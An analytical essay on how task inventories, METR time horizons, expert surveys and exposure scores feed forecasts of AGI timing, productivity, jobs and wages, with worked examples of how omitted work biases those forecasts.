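Forecasters turn task inventories into AGI dates mainly through METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. METR's inventory is far smaller than O\*NET. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite that mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a March technical note, METR (2026) put the suite at about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours.

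To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has tried or succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model attempts every task several times, software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, which gives the model a 40% chance of success on a task that takes a person 24 hours.

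A forecaster plots the horizons against the models' release dates and extends the line. By May, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. If that trend continues, AI would have an even chance of completing a year-long software task by the middle of 2028.

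At this pace the horizon grows tenfold in about a year, so even a large error in the horizon moves the date only modestly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by about four months. The doubling time affects the date much more, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

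The choice of tasks affects horizon estimates more than most of the statistical choices do. In its note, METR calls it the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning code. A better model can also get a shorter horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

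Extending the line also assumes that each doubling of task length is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend that includes the easy stretch could overstate the speed of later progress. Above 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length.

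### Clean tasks and messy work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, well specified and scorable by software. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, and software can't score much of the result. METR calls such work "messier". In its original study, it found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. It also reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

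METR's human completion times have a similar limitation. The people it hires know as little about the project as the AI does, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the software for years might do it much faster by using the kind of local knowledge that task inventories omit. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do an experienced employee's day of work.

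METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If every field kept doubling at the software pace, a field with a time horizon a thousand times shorter would reach today's software level in about three years. Messier work would then delay AGI but not prevent it, though the delay could be far longer if the messier fields improve more slowly.

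METR's November update includes some open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results contrast with TasteVal, where AI beat experts at choosing experiments to reach a goal it could measure. One likely reason is that developers can easily train AI on work that a computer can check, but have more trouble when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

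Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the difference might be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google reported for real work by their own researchers. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

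That figure makes AI look less useful than it is. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam considers. If a fifth of the researchers' requests were impossible, even a perfect AI would only just reach 80%.

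If the ratio of 33 is right and stays constant, agents' performance on real research work is about a year and a half behind their performance on the benchmarks at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continued, the lag would keep growing, which would be a bigger problem for forecasters. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, particularly since researchers may hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

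### Does the software trend hold for other work?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a much broader inventory in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected 12,078 written examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text, and had 41 language models attempt them. Workers with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9 in more than 60,000 evaluations. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the work as it was, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

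Across all models, 60% of results scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models completed about 60% of 90-minute tasks to a usable standard, and by the third quarter of 2025 they completed more than 70%. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, at least as fast as METR's trend.

Mertens and colleagues found that task length affected AI success much less than it does on METR's software tasks. On their pooled curve, an AI that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the same increase in length would cut success to about 28%. Mertens and colleagues call their pattern a "rising tide" because AI improves at short and long tasks together, instead of suddenly mastering all the tasks of a certain length.

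A flat curve makes the time horizon a poor summary of what AI can do. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted imply a 50% horizon of about 100 hours for usable work but only 2.6 hours for work as good as an average employee's, even though the success rates differ by only about 10 percentage points. From the same data, a forecaster who required only usable work would get a horizon nearly 40 times longer than one who required average quality.

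The success rate is a better guide here, and it gives later dates. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They project that by 2030 AI will do most of these tasks to a usable standard 88–97% of the time, but treat this as a fast scenario because progress might slow. Going from 70% to 99% success takes almost five halvings of the failure rate, or 11 to 14 years, so the same trend would reach 99% between about 2036 and 2039. However, the models in the study are now old, and a trend fitted to them misses any acceleration since.

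The study is good evidence that rapid progress extends beyond software. It is weaker evidence about the missing competences, because Mertens and colleagues started with O\*NET tasks and kept only those on which AI would save at least 10% of the time, by GPT-4's estimate. They also turned each task into a written example, and these examples, like GDPval's, give the AI context that a worker might have to find.

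### How much can a small unlisted share matter?

Suppose AI makes the listed part of a job 20 times faster, and 10% of the work is unlisted and stays at human speed. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for the same problem in computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / (u / r + (1 − u) / s)

Here u is the unlisted share of working time, r is how many times faster AI makes the unlisted work, and s is how many times faster it makes the listed work. With u at 0.10, r at 1 and s at 20, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.10 + 0.90/20), or about 6.9. Someone who looked only at the list would expect 20. The unlisted work, originally a tenth of working time, takes up more than two-thirds of the time that remains.

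Making AI faster at the listed work hardly helps. Even if it did that work instantly, the whole job could never run more than 10 times faster. A little progress on the unlisted part makes a much larger difference:

| Speed-up of the unlisted 10% | Whole job if listed work is 20 times faster | Whole job if listed work is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 times | 9.2 times |
| 2 times | 10.5 times | 16.9 times |
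| 5 times | 15.4 times | 34.5 times |
| 20 times | 20 times | 71.4 times |

As with exposure scores, the gap causes no error if AI speeds up listed and unlisted work equally (the bottom row, with listed work 20 times faster), and it makes a forecast too late if AI is better at the unlisted work.

The 10% is an illustration. The limit would be 8 times if unlisted work filled the one hour in eight that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left over. It would be just under 5 times if TaskNet's 21% of reports also accounted for 21% of hours.

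The formula also assumes that the unlisted work will still be needed. Much articulation work exists because several people share a job. If one AI gave a bank both its tax advice and its regulatory advice, nobody would need to reconcile two lawyers' assumptions, and that part of u could disappear. But AI can also create unlisted work, because somebody has to check its output and fit it into everything else. A forecaster who measures u in today's offices could therefore overestimate or underestimate it for offices that use AI.

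How much the gaps shift an AGI date depends on how AGI is defined. The work that takes longest to automate determines the date only if AGI has to do all valuable work, not just most of it.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Some forecasters ask experts for a date instead of extrapolating a trend. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately asked the same about every occupation. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

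This result is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task in nursing, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing a nurse's job. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether the surveyed researchers expected AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and jobs to then remain beyond automation for several generations. The researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the gap either.

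Unlisted work might explain part of it. "Every task" may bring to mind separate things a person could write down, such as taking blood or updating a chart, whereas "occupation" suggests the whole job, including noticing that a patient looks wrong and smoothing over a quarrel on the ward. A researcher who thought AI would learn the unlisted work last would give a later date for the occupation than for the tasks.

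The leftover work probably can't explain all 69 years. The respondents expected machines to master every task they had in mind within 24 years, so the work they left out would have to take almost three times as long. They may also have been thinking about whether society would allow AI nurses, even though the survey told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Or they may have had no settled view, in which case small differences in wording could produce large differences in dates.

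Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking one group when AI will be able to do every task a nurse does, a second when it will be able to do a nurse's job, and a third when it will be able to do everything on a list of nursing tasks that includes handovers, worried relatives and covering for colleagues. If unlisted work explains the gap, the third group's dates should be close to the second's. If they are close to the first's, asking about an occupation probably makes people think of something other than unlisted work, such as regulation.

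AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and concludes that experts see a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103. That is a fair summary if the questions mean the same thing and the difference between the answers is noise. But if respondents thought "occupation" included more work, it averages answers to two different questions.

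A later survey, from December 2024, gives some reason to distrust such dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. This shows that experts can be wrong by decades about something less than two years away. The dates for occupations aren't necessarily 28 years too late as well, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

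### AI research as a test case

Many forecasters care more about AI research than any other occupation, because automating it could speed up progress in everything else. Task lists, benchmarks and records of real work are also all available for it.

O\*NET isn't much help here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the closest occupation, computer and information research scientists, has 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch proposes a list of more than 60 tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project. The category for running things, for example, includes monitoring a training run, maintaining the hardware, and keeping the finished model available to users.

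The researchers split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They took particular care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

According to OpenAI figures reported by Udinmwen, the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). O\*NET's statement about hardware and software could cover both kinds of work, so a single rating for it would hide this difference. Epoch's list separates the two.

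Epoch describes its list as a first attempt, based on published work and brainstorming, with subjective ratings. Like O\*NET, it could omit articulation work. Averaging the ratings would also be misleading, because a project can stall on one task rated 1 even if AI leads on all the others. Future AI may not need to do some of the tasks. People write memos to share their findings, for example, but AI systems might communicate in other ways, so a forecaster who waits for AI to write good memos could be waiting for something irrelevant.

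Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, avoids the list altogether. Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, asks how far output would fall if all the people were removed:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress alone, however slowly, so output falls by less than 100%.
- **Parity:** removing the people slows progress less than removing the AI would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people speeds progress up, because they only get in the way.

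In nearly every part of the economy, removing people would still eliminate all output. A modern farm would produce nothing without workers, however good its tractors were. In April, Cotra thought that AI research hadn't quite reached adequacy, because AI agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks. Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years, and parity perhaps a couple of years later.

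This approach captures unlisted work automatically. If the people who left had been settling disputes or noticing that an experiment made no sense, output would fall whether or not anyone had written those tasks down. The drop is hard to measure, because no company will send its researchers home to find out, and Cotra notes that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI when it could only just do the work. A trial on one small project would be possible, but it would have to run for months, since a research team could probably manage for a week without anyone choosing its next direction.

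Measuring output can also mean relying on a list. Cotra's own definition of full automation, a loss of less than 25%, counts "technical progress on relevant benchmarks". If those benchmarks leave out the kinds of progress that depend most on people, the measured loss will be too small.

The effect of removing the AI is easier to estimate, because companies did research without it until recently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

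If AI alone had doubled the pace of progress, removing it would cut that pace in half. AI would still be far short of parity with people if removing them would stop nearly everything. Under the bottleneck formula, the pace doubles if AI makes all the work twice as fast, or if it makes 53% of the work 20 times faster and leaves the rest alone. In the second case, the pace can barely get past a doubling unless AI starts on the remaining work, so the two cases have very different futures. We can't tell which case applies from the overall speed-up.

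In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a person a few days. People still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. This fits the scenario in which part of the work stays at human speed, although OpenAI may also keep people in charge of such decisions for safety.

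Experiments that fix the task leave those decisions out. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This cleanly measures how much a better model helps once somebody has chosen the problem, but it excludes the time a researcher spends deciding whether the script is worth improving.

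### Why have most forecasts been too late?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, even though the gaps suggest that forecasts based on task lists should be too early. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Todd had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most.

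Cotra had the same experience. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Epoch AI, however, found that median forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. Forecasters may therefore do reasonably well over a year or less and fall behind when progress speeds up.

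These errors are about scores, and they don't show whether a high score means that AI can do the job. A forecaster could predict FrontierMath scores perfectly and still be wrong about what a mathematician's work involves. Todd and most other forecasters greatly underestimated the scores but correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Anyone who had expected a 94% score to transform the economy would have been wrong. Slow adoption could also explain the lack of effects, so this is only modest evidence that the scores exaggerate what AI can do at work.

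A simple calculation shows how the errors combine. Suppose that in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, a forecaster decided that AGI would arrive once AI could do real tasks lasting a month, or 160 hours. That is 32 times longer, which takes exactly five doublings. Horizons had been doubling roughly every six months, but the faster recent pace is 3.6 months. If AI also has to reach a benchmark horizon 33 times longer before it can do the same work in a real office, as Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests, the forecast needs about five more doublings:

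| | Benchmark tasks match real work | Real work needs a 33 times longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubling every 6 months** | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| **Doubling every 3.6 months** | July 2027 | January 2029 |

A forecaster who neither updated the pace nor adjusted for real work would have said July 2028, only six months before the date with both corrections. Updating the pace alone would bring the forecast forward to July 2027, and adjusting for real work alone would push it back to 2031. A forecast can therefore look accurate because its errors offset each other, and Todd's evidence that scores rose faster than forecasters expected doesn't by itself justify moving every AGI date closer.

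The calculation holds the ratio fixed at 33. If AI performance is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, as Naam's few months of data suggest, the dates in the right-hand column are too early. If AI companies start training directly on the messier work, performance on it could catch up, and those dates would be too late. Forecasters could track the ratio by measuring each new model on both benchmark tasks and real work, at the same success rate.

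## How do the gaps bias forecasts of jobs, wages and output?

Forecasters also use task lists to predict how AI will change output, employment and pay, whether or not anyone builds AGI. The work missing from these lists has made little difference to the best-known forecast of output, but it probably makes many forecasts of job losses too high, and it can change whether pay is predicted to rise or fall.

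### Output as a share times a saving

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. The calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* relies on Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of the economy. It needs only two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

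Acemoglu based the share of tasks AI would affect on the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, were exposed. He expected firms to find AI worth paying for in only 23% of those within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI tools had cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving came to 14.4% of the total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

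Acemoglu suspected that even this estimate was too high, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn. He expected AI to save less in harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and nobody has an objective measure of success. Much of the work that inventories omit fits this description. Adjusting for hard tasks lowered his estimate to about 0.55%, a figure he still gave in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

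The discount turns out to matter less than the other inputs. If AI saves a quarter as much on a hard task as on an easy one, about 22% of the affected tasks would have to be hard to bring 0.66% down to 0.55%. Other assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| No discount for hard tasks | 0.66% |
| 22% of affected tasks are hard | 0.55% |
| 50% of affected tasks are hard | 0.41% |
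| 21% of work is unlisted and AI saves nothing on it | 0.52% |
| 21% of work is unlisted and AI affects twice as large a share of it | 0.80% |
| Firms use AI for all exposed tasks, not 23% of them | 2.9% |
| Firms use AI for all exposed tasks and save 90% of the labour cost | 9.6% |

The 21% comes from TaskNet and is the share of reported tasks missing from O\*NET. Even if a fifth of all work is missing from O\*NET, the estimate stays below 1%. Changing the assumptions about how much firms use AI and how much it saves them can raise the estimate more than tenfold.

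Those assumptions are also the most out of date. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with the ones Anthropic used in January 2026. Both sets cover just under a fifth of the US wage bill. But the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure, from 2022 and 2023, found that AI made tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times faster, while Anthropic's figures from Claude conversations in late 2025 were speedups of 9 to 12 times. Anthropic also left out the test of whether AI is worth paying for, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. A rough check gives a similar answer, since saving 90% of the time on 19% of the work saves about 17% in total, or 1.7 points a year for ten years.

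Anthropic's estimate fell by at least a third, to between 0.7 and 1.2 points, once its analysts allowed for tasks on which Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the job, which matter more when the savings are large. Acemoglu's discount was a sixth.

Acemoglu's savings are too low for current AI, but Anthropic's are probably too high. A log of a conversation doesn't show how long the person later spent checking the answer, and in GDPval the checking and redoing reduced a 90-fold speed-up to 1.12. Anthropic also sells the product. Others have kept Acemoglu's method and changed the inputs, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which assumes that AI affects more occupations and affects them more strongly. The official statistics had begun to show signs of productivity gains from AI by March 2026, in the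 judgement of Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the savings grow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Jones and Tonetti in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that improve slowly hold back the whole economy. A shortage of people can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) found that productivity in its model is particularly sensitive to tasks that few workers do. The scores from Eloundou and colleagues tend to give such tasks less weight, and O\*NET may not list them at all.

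An output forecast will be too high if it leaves out work that AI helps with less than the work it includes. The error is small when AI saves a few per cent of costs, but could be large in a forecast of explosive growth.

### Why exposed tasks don't add up to lost jobs

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five or perhaps ten years AI would read scans better than they could. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that the country is short of radiologists. An ageing population explains part of the shortage. But radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain findings to others and sign reports, so AI could do the task Hinton had in mind without doing the whole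 job.

A forecaster with a complete list could make a similar mistake by adding up the tasks as if they were independent. Economists often illustrate the problem with an O-ring model, which Michael Kremer named in 1993 after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the simplest version, the value of the output depends on the quality of every step multiplied together:

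output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If ten steps each have a quality of 99%, the output is worth about 90% of its maximum. If one of them drops to 50%, the output drops to about 46%, even though the average quality of the steps is still 94%. An exposure score is an average, so the one step that ruins the product barely changes it. The formula also implies that fixing the weak step is worth more when the other nine are better, so if AI does nine steps well, an employer has more reason to pay for a person who is good at the tenth.

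The order of the steps matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer and colleagues, uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist can check just the report instead of each step. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. A longer chain still needs only one check, but it is more likely to go wrong somewhere.

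Suppose each check takes 30 minutes and AI tries again until its work passes. AI gets the data right 90% of the time, the analysis 50% and the report 90%. The data scientist could do the analysis by hand in 20 minutes. If AI's own running time is negligible, the expected human time is:

| Who does what | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| AI does all three steps and the person checks each one | 127 minutes |
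| AI does the data and the report, and the person does the analysis | 87 minutes |
| AI does all three steps and the person checks only the report | 74 minutes |

Considered alone, the analysis is work for a person, who needs 20 minutes to do it, while checking AI's version would take an expected hour. But when the analysis is part of the chain, it is quicker to let AI do it. Rating each task in isolation would therefore underestimate how much AI does. The advantage depends on the data scientist being able to spot a bad analysis from the report. The report alone might not have revealed the error when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a finding about other models.

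Unlisted work can interrupt a sequence of tasks that AI could otherwise do together. For example, between finding the data and building the analysis, someone may have to call the sales department to ask why the March figures look odd. O\*NET is unlikely to list the call, so the two tasks would appear to be adjacent steps that AI could do together. If AI can't make the call, the firm needs a person between the two steps, and a forecast based on the list overstates how much labour the firm can save.

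To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. They had a language model order each occupation's tasks, and separately used business processes that practitioners had written down step by step. In both sets, people gave AI adjacent steps more often than chance would produce. They were also more likely to give AI a particular kind of step when AI also did the steps next to it. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less where those steps were scattered. Comparing similar steps across workflows makes it less likely that AI's steps cluster only because neighbouring steps are alike, but it doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the difference.

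Leaving out the connecting steps makes forecasts of job losses too high as long as those steps need a person. It may also make the losses look too gradual. If AI can eventually phone the sales department, the firm can hand over the whole sequence of steps at once, so a job could seem safe for years and then change quickly. The firm might also reorganise so that nobody needs to call.

### Which work becomes more valuable?

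When AI takes over part of a job, the worker usually has more time for the rest. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) built a model in which workers have to do every task in their occupation, including those they are bad at. They sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. A single category took up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

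In a projection where language models automated information processing, office workers who had been especially good at it left for other occupations and earned less. Those who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating stayed and earned more. The biggest gains went to people who moved into office jobs from other occupations, who had avoided office work because they were bad at processing information.

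The tasks that gained value in this projection involve relational and articulation work, which O\*NET covers poorly. If O\*NET gives these tasks too little time, the model will underestimate the gains of people who are good at them. However, this holds only if people, rather than AI, keep doing such work. Freund and Mann took their automation scenario from the 2023 exposure scores, and the workers who gain in it would lose their advantage if AI also became good at coordination.

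A list can also omit work that doesn't exist yet. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller identified new jobs from the occupations people wrote in on census forms. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. These workers earned more than similar people in older jobs, probably because few others had the expertise yet. The premium was four times larger for new work created by technology than for other new work, such as conference planning, and it shrank as more people learned the job.

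A forecast that subtracts automated tasks from today's list and adds nothing will therefore predict too few jobs. The correction may be modest, though. Reaching 18% took several decades, an average of about 0.4 percentage points of employment a year, and some of the new jobs replaced old ones. If AI displaced workers much faster than that, new work would have to appear faster than it has in the past to offset the losses. AI may also learn some new tasks before many people are trained to do them. Prompt design, one of the tasks TaskNet added to the list, could be an early example.

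### Producing work and judging it

Checking AI's output is an obvious candidate for work that gains value. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates execution, which produces a first version of something, from evaluation, which decides whether it is correct and fit to use. An exposure score measures whether AI can do a task but doesn't record whether the person contributes execution or evaluation.

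In Gan's model, AI reduces the need for people to execute, but some evaluation always needs a person. In Gan's example, if execution makes up 60% of an occupation and AI cuts human execution by 10%, total human work falls by 7.5%. If execution makes up 40%, total human work falls by 5.7%. Easier execution also produces more output to check. Suppose software can check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the output doubles but the number of people doesn't change, the share checked falls to 40%.

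Gan scored all 19,265 O\*NET task statements for execution. On a random sample of 200, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average ratings of four people who hadn't seen the scores. Since 2012, employment had grown more slowly in white-collar occupations with more execution, and this pattern didn't change after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The gap in growth shrank by about four-fifths when Gan compared occupations only within the same broad family. It may mostly reflect the long decline of clerical work rather than AI.

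In Gan's statistical model, adding O\*NET's whole-occupation ratings for activities such as inspecting and coaching explained a further 5.8% of the variation in employment growth between 2019 and 2025. Adding the score from task statements explained only 0.6% to 1.1%. So the database contained useful information about evaluation, but most of it was outside the task list.

People may also need experience doing a task to evaluate it well, and no task inventory records this dependence. People often learn to recognise a bad contract by drafting contracts and having them sent back. If AI does the drafting, firms may have enough experienced reviewers now and too few in fifteen years. Gan describes this possibility but points out that nobody can test it until the affected generation becomes senior.

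### Why the same exposure can raise or lower pay

Bookkeepers and accounting clerks illustrate Autor and Thompson's point that pay can rise when machines take over the easy part of a job. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over many of their simpler tasks and employment fell by a third, but real hourly pay rose by nearly 40%, according to MIT Sloan. Someone who correctly forecast the fall in employment could easily have wrongly forecast a fall in pay too.

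Early evidence suggests that generative AI has similar effects. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release in occupations with many exposed tasks. Adverts measure hiring plans, so this isn't an estimate of jobs lost. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises Klein Teeselink and Carey's finding that wages, by contrast, rose slightly in the two and a half years after the release in jobs where the exposed tasks were the less skilled ones.

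To predict whether pay will rise or fall, a forecaster has to compare the tasks exposed to AI with the rest of the job, including any unlisted work. Suppose a job has two listed tasks that take equal time, with expertise ratings of 4 and 6 out of 10, and AI takes over the one rated 6. The average rating of the listed tasks falls from 5 to 4, so the forecaster expects lower pay and more applicants. But if the worker also spends as much time as each listed task takes on unlisted work rated 9, such as calming clients who are about to leave, the true average rises from 6.3 to 6.5, so the remaining job is harder and pay should rise.

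If the unlisted work were chasing late replies, rated 1, the average would fall from 3.7 to 2.5, and the pay forecast would be too high. Omissions therefore make wage forecasts too low where the missing work is expert and too high where it is menial.

### How well does exposure predict the use of AI?

Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher compared AI exposure scores with what workers in a national survey reported using AI for. Depending on the score, exposure explained 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks. The best scores are informative but leave about half of the variation unexplained.

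Missing competences are only one possible reason why workers' use of AI differs from what their exposure would suggest. Clerical workers used AI less than expected, and Bick and colleagues think this may be because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they work used it more than expected. Use was lowest for personal services and for tasks that involve manual work or dealing directly with people or equipment, where worries about liability may discourage it. A nurse may avoid AI because it can't do the work, because the hospital forbids it, or because the nurse would be blamed for a mistake.

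For most tasks, fewer than half of the people who do them use AI to help. This variation is hard to explain with an exposure score, which gives everyone with the same listed task the same rating. Some non-users may be slower to try new tools, while others may face a harder version of the task, like the lawyer who advises a bank instead of a tenant. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask non-users whether they have tried AI for the task and, if so, what went wrong.

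Comparisons with employment give even less support to simple forecasts of job loss. Levanon tested two widely used exposure indices against official employment figures for 2025 and found that one had a modest positive correlation (0.28) with job growth. Much professional work scores at least as high as clerical work on both indices, but clerical and sales employment fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew faster than before. This pattern would fit professional jobs containing more unlisted interpretation and judgement. It also fits the older decline of clerical work that Gan found, so it can't show how much the missing competences matter.

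### Young workers and tacit knowledge

The strongest sign that AI may be reducing employment comes from US payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

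The 19% compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen by about 11%. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

They suggest that tacit knowledge may explain the difference between age groups. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes them as saying that AI may replace "codified knowledge", the book-learning at the core of formal education, more easily than the tricks people pick up with experience. New graduates have plenty of book-learning but little experience. If this is right, a single exposure score for an occupation understates the risk to its youngest workers and overstates it for everyone else.

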